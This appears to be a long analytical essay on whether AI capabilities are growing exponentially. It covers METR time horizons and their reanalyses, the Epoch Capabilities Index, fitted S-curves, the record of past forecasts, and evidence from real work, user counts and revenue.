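METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount, b. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t).

The curve f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. It cannot fall as that time increases, but the data determine where it is steep and flat. To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out some families of tasks, fitted each method to the rest and predicted the results for the tasks left out. Their two versions did better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures.

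For most task lengths the curve is close to a straight line, as METR assumed, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's plot.

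The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, but those for the strongest models barely change. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

But there may be other flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks in this data set run out. If a task that takes people a month is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a week, horizons would rise sharply even if the models kept improving at the same pace. If month-long tasks are far more difficult, horizons would stall despite that steady improvement.

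Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability, a, directly. After a simple rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring this ability all along.

METR's formula relates the horizon t₅₀ to ability a by t₅₀ = 2^(a/b). In the earlier example, where b is 0.6, raising a from 4.2 to 4.8 and then to 5.4 raises the horizon from 128 minutes to 256 and then to 512. If a goes up by the same amount every year, ability measured by a grows linearly while the horizon grows exponentially, even though both come from the same model and the same test results.

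### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index in which Epoch AI summarizes many benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), follows the linear description. It uses nearly the same formula as METR. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With s = 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit higher scores 73%, and a model two units higher scores 88%. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. This lets it compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

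Unlike METR, Epoch AI has no measurements of how long tasks take humans, so it can't convert its scale into time. This lets the index combine very different benchmarks, but it also means that the zero point and the size of the units are conventions. Epoch AI currently puts GPT-5 at 150, and could have put it at 3 or at 1,000 without changing any prediction, so it makes no sense to say that a model with an ECI of 165 is 10% more capable than GPT-5.

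The ECI of the best models has been rising roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Over the same period, time horizons have grown exponentially. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it doubles 2.8 times a year, so each doubling corresponds to about 5 points on the ECI. The same progress therefore looks steady on a plot of the ECI and increasingly steep on a plot of time horizons with a linear scale.

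The same growth can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Each whole step on the earthquake magnitude scale means about 32 times as much energy, so a series of earthquakes whose magnitudes rose by one each year would grow linearly in magnitude but exponentially in energy. Seismologists can say exactly what both scales measure because energy is a physical quantity with its own unit, but nobody has found an equivalent quantity for AI ability.

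The straight line on the ECI is also partly a product of its formula. The formula uses a logistic curve, so on any given benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same improvement as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves might fit the scores about as well, but they would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The overall trend would probably look similar, but a slight bend in the line could appear or disappear.

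Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers and companies have focused their reinforcement learning. It found no speedup on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models.

Changes in the benchmarks may explain some of the acceleration. Benchmark designers write tests to tell current models apart, and around 2024 they produced many new ones on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. A new mix of tests can make an index rise faster even if the models improve at the same pace as before. METR's tasks also change in kind, from very short software actions to longer tasks, and the best models progressed to the longer ones at about the same time. The acceleration in both the ECI and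 time horizons is therefore weaker evidence of faster progress than it would be if the two measures were fully independent.

Progress may have sped up again recently, at least at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's models had also gained ECI points at about twice the earlier rate. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

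### Does ability have a unit?

Psychologists ran into this difficulty long before anyone tested AI. If one student gets six answers right out of ten and another gets three, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not twice as good. The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that psychologists assume, but haven't shown, that traits such as intelligence are measurable quantities. The usual statistical methods produce a scale with evenly spaced numbers, but the even spacing comes from the methods' assumptions, so equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in the trait.

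Any rule that keeps AI models' scores in the same order, such as squaring them or taking their logarithms, produces another scale that ranks the models identically. Growth will look linear on one of these scales, exponential on another, and on a third it will level off. Without an independent reason to prefer one scale, the claim that AI ability is growing exponentially is neither true nor false, and the same goes for the claim that it is growing linearly.

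Treating the length of a task as the ability needed to do it leads to odd results, even though time has a true zero and equal units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have added more ability than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

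The exponential trend might even come from the human completion times used in the measurement. The time people need tends to multiply as problems get harder. A mathematics student may answer one question in seconds, the next in an hour, and one from a more advanced course in weeks. Skilled people also tend to be faster than less skilled ones by some factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. METR's data fit this pattern. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and a model with multiplicative errors describes the data reasonably well.

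If the time people need to complete a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, then a model that steadily masters more difficult tasks will have an exponentially growing time horizon. A child who progresses steadily from times tables to university mathematics would show the same curve. On this view, METR's plot is accurate, but its shape reflects both how long people take to solve hard problems and how fast AI is improving.

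Despite this argument, the horizon is still worth measuring. Employers pay for work by the hour, and a model that can finish a two-day job can do useful work that a model limited to ten-minute jobs cannot, regardless of how much they differ in ability. Hours may therefore be a better unit than ability for judging which tasks a model can take over. This leaves open how closely METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks resemble such jobs.

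Changing the scale of a plot doesn't change the order of the models. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4, and Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5, whether the plot shows percentages, ECI points or hours. But the order doesn't show how close a model is to a particular standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, not even the two with the highest ECI, met the standard for an employee.

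The finding of exponential growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete also withstands scrutiny, since time has natural units and reanalysis gives a similar doubling time. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, with much longer time horizons in some than in others. On video-understanding tasks, however, METR found that the time humans took was a poor guide to whether an AI model would succeed, and where that is so, a horizon in hours has little meaning.

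## Is the growth curve about to flatten?

Time horizons on software tasks have grown exponentially for about seven years. No quantity can grow that way forever, but past measurements say very little about when the growth will end. Imagine two quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000,000. For a logistic curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling K, the value after t periods is

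N(t) = K × 2^t / (K − 1 + 2^t).

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

After five periods the two curves differ by 3%, although one ceiling is a thousand times as high as the other. Someone who measured 31.5 instead of 31.0 would put the lower ceiling at about 1,950, nearly twice its true value, and someone who measured 32 would find no ceiling. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its horizons, warning that with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can "yield wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

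The formula also shows that the slowdown becomes obvious late. A logistic curve falls to half the value of the matching exponential only at its inflection point, when it has reached half its ceiling and can no longer double. The choice of tasks alone can move METR's horizons by a factor of two, so an error that large in the newest horizons could hide a slowdown almost until the inflection point.

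The exponential growth in horizons so far is at least not a product of METR's method. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the calculation doesn't push the results toward any particular curve over time.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the slowdown had already begun. They used METR's original horizons for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a logistic curve fitted to its data would have its inflection point far in the future. The three researchers fitted one to the newer data and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025.

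A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. According to figures that tdo collected, OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released that July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The fitted curve must therefore have been at roughly 1 hour 40 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

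The S-curve matched the past horizons much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so it can never do noticeably worse than one fitted to the same data by the same rule. The two curves were also fitted by different rules. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 20% error the same weight for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, so a 20% error counts as 24 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon but less than half a second for GPT-2. As a result, the eight models released since September 2024 determined almost all of their curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they judged every curve on the data used to fit it.

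Those eight models also depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* warns against drawing large conclusions from the rise in METR's plot because only 14 of METR's original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025. The warning applies equally to a bend in the plot.

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treated a model's horizon as a product of two abilities:

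horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning).

Base ability comes from text-prediction training and from later training that does not involve reasoning. Reasoning ability comes from the extra training that reasoning models get, and it counts as zero for all other models. The constants c and g set how much each ability contributes, and each ability follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability reached its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, growth in base ability slowed because larger models became too expensive, and reasoning training arrived in time to keep the horizon rising.

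The argument depends on multiplying the abilities. If a technology has three components that each double every year, their product grows by a factor of 8 a year. Growth drops to a factor of 4 when one component levels off, then to 2 when another does, and stops when the third does. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth must end without new components, so their forecast depends on whether researchers will find another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues leave that question open.

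### What happened to the fit

When the paper came out, METR had already published an estimate above the implied ceiling. It had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its plot on December 19, 2025, with a horizon of about five hours on the original tasks. The paper's fit used 15 models and did not include Opus 4.5. The five-hour estimate was very uncertain, so it did not refute the S-curve by itself.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the implied ceiling by the same proportion brings it to a little over five hours. The interval that Cotra quotes for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so practically all of it lies above even the adjusted ceiling, and the single S-curve was wrong within months. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported horizons of up to 27 hours. They used another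 new set of tasks, but that is unlikely to account for a five- to eightfold gap.

The model with two abilities is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and flattens only afterward. A component on an S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so if reasoning ability passed that point in June 2026, growth should have slowed noticeably by the autumn. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November shows no slowdown, but a fitted doubling time averages growth over a longer period than one summer. Testing a few more models on the same tasks would show whether growth has slowed.

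Ge and colleagues described their paper as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast rather than a rebuttal. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the aim stated in its abstract is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to establish a rigorous forecast. That more modest claim is better supported than the title, because the same 15 horizons can support either a plateau or continued doubling, depending on how one measures the error.

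### Testing curves on later data

A fairer test compares curves on data they weren't fitted to. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to early results, used each curve to predict later results, then added one more result and repeated the process. An overly flexible curve has no automatic advantage in this test, because fitting the quirks of past data usually makes its predictions worse.

Epoch AI ran the test on its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It used the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a straight line there means the horizons are growing exponentially.

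| Curve | What it would mean for time horizons |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant doubling time |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A constant doubling time within each group |
| A line with at most one break | A doubling time that may change once |
| Log-augmented, quadratic or power-law curve | A doubling time that keeps shrinking |
| Exponential curve | A doubling time that shrinks by the same factor in each equal period |
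| Hyperbolic curve | An infinite horizon on a definite date |

On the first three measures, the separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months, and checked that the conclusion did not depend on a single model or on how often companies released new ones. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate or whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up.

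WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fit it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that test and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why reasoning models did not speed up progress there. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are poor evidence about work that is hard to score, such as editing a report or managing a project.

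None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study did not directly test for a plateau. Its results still count against Ge and colleagues' single S-curve, because a logistic curve bends only downward on a logarithmic plot and the horizons had bent upward. Two S-curves can produce an upward bend when the second begins, so the results are compatible with the model that separates base and reasoning abilities. Both papers attribute the recent speedup to reasoning models and differ mainly in whether the second trend has a built-in ceiling.

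### "Every exponential becomes an S-curve"

People often dismiss forecasts of continued growth by saying that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees, but argues that this doesn't tell us when growth will slow. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would too, but both trends continued. His main example is an S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues, which the next AI model released far exceeded.

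The best way to predict the end of a trend, in Alexander's view, is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist can forecast when an outbreak will peak by estimating how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version the essay uses, the chance that a trend of age A ends within the next s years is

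s / (A + s).

If rapid progress in AI began in 2019, the trend is seven years old. It then has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. The faster growth of reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, so by December 2026 it was about 2.2 years old. The same formula gives it a 48% chance of ending within two years, although growth might then only return to its earlier exponential rate. The formula also assumes a particular distribution of lifetimes, and Alexander admits to not knowing what that would mean for AI. Lindy's law is therefore useful mainly for answering people who are sure that growth is about to stop, and it gives no reason to be confident that growth will continue.

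Critics' stronger argument is that technological progress is a series of stacked S-curves, and nobody can predict when the next one will start. A long run of well-timed inventions looks like a smooth exponential in hindsight, but nothing guarantees that the next invention will arrive before the current one stops producing gains. Ge and colleagues make this argument about METR's forecast, which they say amounts to predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming. The airspeed record also fits the argument, since no successor to the ramjet ever came.

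Funding for AI and interest in it collapsed in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, in periods known as AI winters. But performance doesn't necessarily stall when enthusiasm drops, and the winters are hard to see on a plot of how well computers played chess. Researchers in a large field also work on many ideas at once, so progress depends less on the timing of any one idea.

A slowdown may come without warning. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so its growth fades as gradually as it took off, but growth that depends on money, chips and electricity could continue at full speed until one of them runs short. The data through November 2026 show no bend, which is good evidence that the plateau had not arrived but much weaker evidence that it was far away. METR looked directly for causes of a slowdown when it examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary,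 it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, although it could not publish much of the evidence.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI kept improving after late 2024, despite a common claim at the time that pre-training larger models to predict more text no longer improved them much. Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers thought AI's abilities were leveling off before reasoning models arrived. The claim about pre-training was partly right, because models without reasoning have improved much more slowly than those with it. But developers could also improve models by adding reasoning, so AI as a whole didn't level off.

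GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many people who had expected a leap. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that the best models might reach a horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Several companies had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but none had produced a very large jump. Even so, ryan_greenblatt found that horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term.

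GPT-5 was close to the long-run trend. Its horizon was 49% longer than that of o3, released 113 days earlier, and growth at that pace doubles the horizon in just under 200 days. People who saw the start of a plateau were comparing the model with their hopes for it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) cautioned readers against treating disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their own thesis that AI will change society gradually.

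When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September with a slightly shorter horizon than GPT-5, some observers again expected the growth in horizons to flatten into an S-curve soon. In November, Opus 4.5 reached more than twice GPT-5's horizon. Record-setting models normally arrive a few months apart, so a short pause is weak evidence of a plateau.

Some of the skepticism in those months was correct. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which describes extremely fast progress, included a curve on which the best models would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached that success rate only on 25-minute tasks, a commenter on tdo's page doubted that any model would handle tasks eight times as long that year, and none did. *AI 2027* also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about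 75%.

Famous predictions by technology leaders have also often expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted five settled forecasts by September 2026 and graded four as misses. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one hit was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The unsigned site aims to collect the loudest predictions, which are the most likely to be exaggerated, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

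Larger groups of forecasters have done better. In a survey that asked for predictions for the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Epoch AI found that the median was also fairly close on tests of software engineering and computer use. For computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

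Since then, most errors have been underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
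|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
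| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but he still didn't expect scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. The ratio of right to wrong answers rose from about 0.7 at the end of 2025 to almost 16 nine months later. The mathematics forecast from the survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was even further off, with a median about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a mathematical result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

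Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Someone who expected anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd also reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027*, so the scenario was too fast, but closer than most forecasts that expected a slower pace.

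This scorecard has weaknesses. Todd chose which forecasts to review and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the results support a position Todd already held. Only five of Todd's own forecasts were formal, of which three fell within the stated range and two were much too slow. Most of the big surprises were in mathematics and programming. Forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now were right, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

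The errors also share a cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same underestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, so the many missed forecasts are little more than one wrong guess. If progress had returned to its earlier pace, the same forecasts would all have been too optimistic.

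Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. When the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident in, their ranges for a question about programming contests were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. People who predict a plateau are as prone to this overconfidence as those who expect the doubling to continue.

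## Does the growth show up in real work, use and revenue?

Nearly all the evidence that AI's abilities grow exponentially comes from tasks written by test designers, which are tidier than most jobs. A program can score them, nothing changes while the model works, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR acknowledged these differences in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, and found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks.

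METR scored its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR should have made this its main result. He also criticizes METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. In the main set, METR had about three successful attempts per task. Most were by people its staff knew, who were paid by the hour, with uncertain bonuses for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. When METR tried some problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders, so a "five-hour" task may take one hour for someone who knows the code.

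A uniform error in the human times would not affect the doubling time, but Witkin argues that the error is probably not uniform. Experts would save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, so the true growth would be slower than METR measured. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors replied to critics that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, which leaves little room for such errors to change the trend.

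If the shortest times are right and the longest are 18 times too long, with the error growing steadily in between, the measured doubling time of seven months would become about ten. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so 9.1 real doublings remain. That is a large correction, but growth would still be exponential. According to the note, the apparent acceleration in 2025 is less secure, because most of the longest tasks had no measured human times.

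Low success on messy tasks is also weak evidence about growth. In its 2025 paper, METR found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier half of its tasks.

The METR author defends the growth rate but not the popular reading of the graph, that a horizon of X hours means people can hand over any job shorter than X. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

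### Work that a program cannot score

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

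*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that METR has only a few such tasks. It is also impossible to calculate a doubling time from grades like "borderline". The results show that models were weaker at judgment than at coding, but not how fast the gap was closing.

The way developers train models helps explain the gap. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Software can score huge numbers of programs cheaply and reliably by running them. A choice of research direction is harder to score, because it may take a year to learn whether it was a good one. Human essay graders are slow and expensive, and if they tend to prefer confident prose, training will reward it.

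This also biases the tests. According to the METR note, developers can train on anything that a program can grade, so tests with automatic scoring have to draw on the work that is easiest to train on.

### What OpenAI and Google see inside their own companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. Naam used METR's trend to convert models' ECI scores into 80% horizons, then compared these with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google employees gave to AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI employees' tasks and 41 times as long as those for Google employees' tasks. Faisal gives the horizons on employees' tasks as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizons must have been roughly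 nine hours and six hours. Naam concludes that the well-known charts mislead people about both AI's current abilities and their growth.

The OpenAI figures come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the success rates for tasks that agents (models that act on their own over many steps) finished without anyone stepping in. METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups.

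| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October matches the 16 minutes in Naam's comparison. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, so it doubled about every five months. That falls between METR's original estimate of the doubling time, seven months, and its latest, 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changed. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but still failed a good share of short ones.

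Two groups of tasks on two dates can't establish a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The tasks also changed, and researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. Still, the data support Naam's claim about reliability much better than the claim that real ability grows far more slowly than METR's trend.

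OpenAI and METR also probably measure different things. According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI system looks through researchers' sessions, estimates how long "a human" would have needed and judges whether the agent succeeded, leaving out unclear cases. OpenAI doesn't describe this human any further. If the estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's code, METR's outsiders might need 5 to 18 times as long for the same tasks. Allowing for that would shrink the 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

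Impossible requests would also have a large effect, an objection Naam has responded to. If 10% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to succeed at all the others, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero regardless of its ability. METR's tasks avoid this problem because they are supposed to be solvable, but an employee may have to find out that a request can't be fulfilled.

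Part of the gap is real. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, according to Newsroom America. In the September edition, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work matters as well as its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) likewise describes AI as automating some parts of AI research while humans remain involved.

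### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index avoids several of these difficulties by using projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architecture, product design and video animation. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced the index and reported that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

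So the best agent went from one success for every 39 failures to about seven successes for every ten failures. That ratio grew 27-fold in a little over a year, doubling about every 2.6 months. Two scores are too few to tell what curve the progress followed. One model also accounts for much of the rise, since Anthropic's table lists both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at only about 21%.

This is the strongest evidence that progress extends beyond artificial tests and work that a program can score. But each project comes with a finished brief, so the agent doesn't have to decide what the client needs or whether the project is worth doing. METR found models weak at these kinds of judgment. The best agent's results also fell short 59% of the time, so a client would have to inspect every one.

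### Why use can lag behind ability

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects depends more on people and organizations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable work and its performance on open-ended work.

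If AI completely takes over six hours of a ten-hour job, the worker still has to do the other four. That makes the worker at most 2.5 times as productive, however good the AI becomes at its share. OpenAI expects the same in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the bottlenecks. To go further, companies have to reorganize the job rather than just install a better model, for instance by changing who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

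Better models can shorten the delay, because a reliable model needs less checking and fewer changes to the way people work. So Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument gives reason to expect AI's effects to lag behind its abilities, but it can't be used to predict how long the delay will be. User and sales figures measure more directly how fast AI is spreading.

### Users and revenue

OpenAI has occasionally published counts of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI and Anthropic usually state their sales as annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. The table breaks the growth in these figures into periods.

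| Measure | Period | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | November 2023 to October 2025 | 100 million to 800 million | 8 months |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 million to 900 million | Over 2 years |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue | January 2025 to April 2026 | $1 billion to $30 billion | 3 months |
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Almost tripled, to $10 billion | About 8 months |
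| OpenAI's annualized revenue | End of September to end of November 2026 | About $50 billion, roughly unchanged | No growth |

The number of ChatGPT users grew exponentially for about two years. OpenAI's count of 400 million in February 2025 falls almost exactly on the exponential curve connecting 100 million and 800 million. Then growth slowed sharply. Growth had to slow eventually because the world has about eight billion people, so one billion users can double only three times.

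Demand for computing power can keep growing after the number of users levels off, because people can also use AI more heavily. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer more than $600 in mid-August 2026. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI. Some of that fourfold increase could come from more expensive models, and researchers at the company that sells the models are a poor guide to ordinary customers.

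Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than any other series in the table. According to the company's own announcements, its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, over $5 billion that August, about $9 billion at the end of the year and over $30 billion in April 2026. The doubling time was roughly three months at first, then five, then less than two, so growth over these fifteen months fits an exponential only loosely.

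OpenAI's revenue rose quickly until the autumn of 2026 and then apparently stopped growing. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says its revenue is "rapidly growing". At the previous year's pace, annualized revenue would have risen about 20%, or $10 billion, in those two months, so the pause is noticeable but too short to show that growth has ended.

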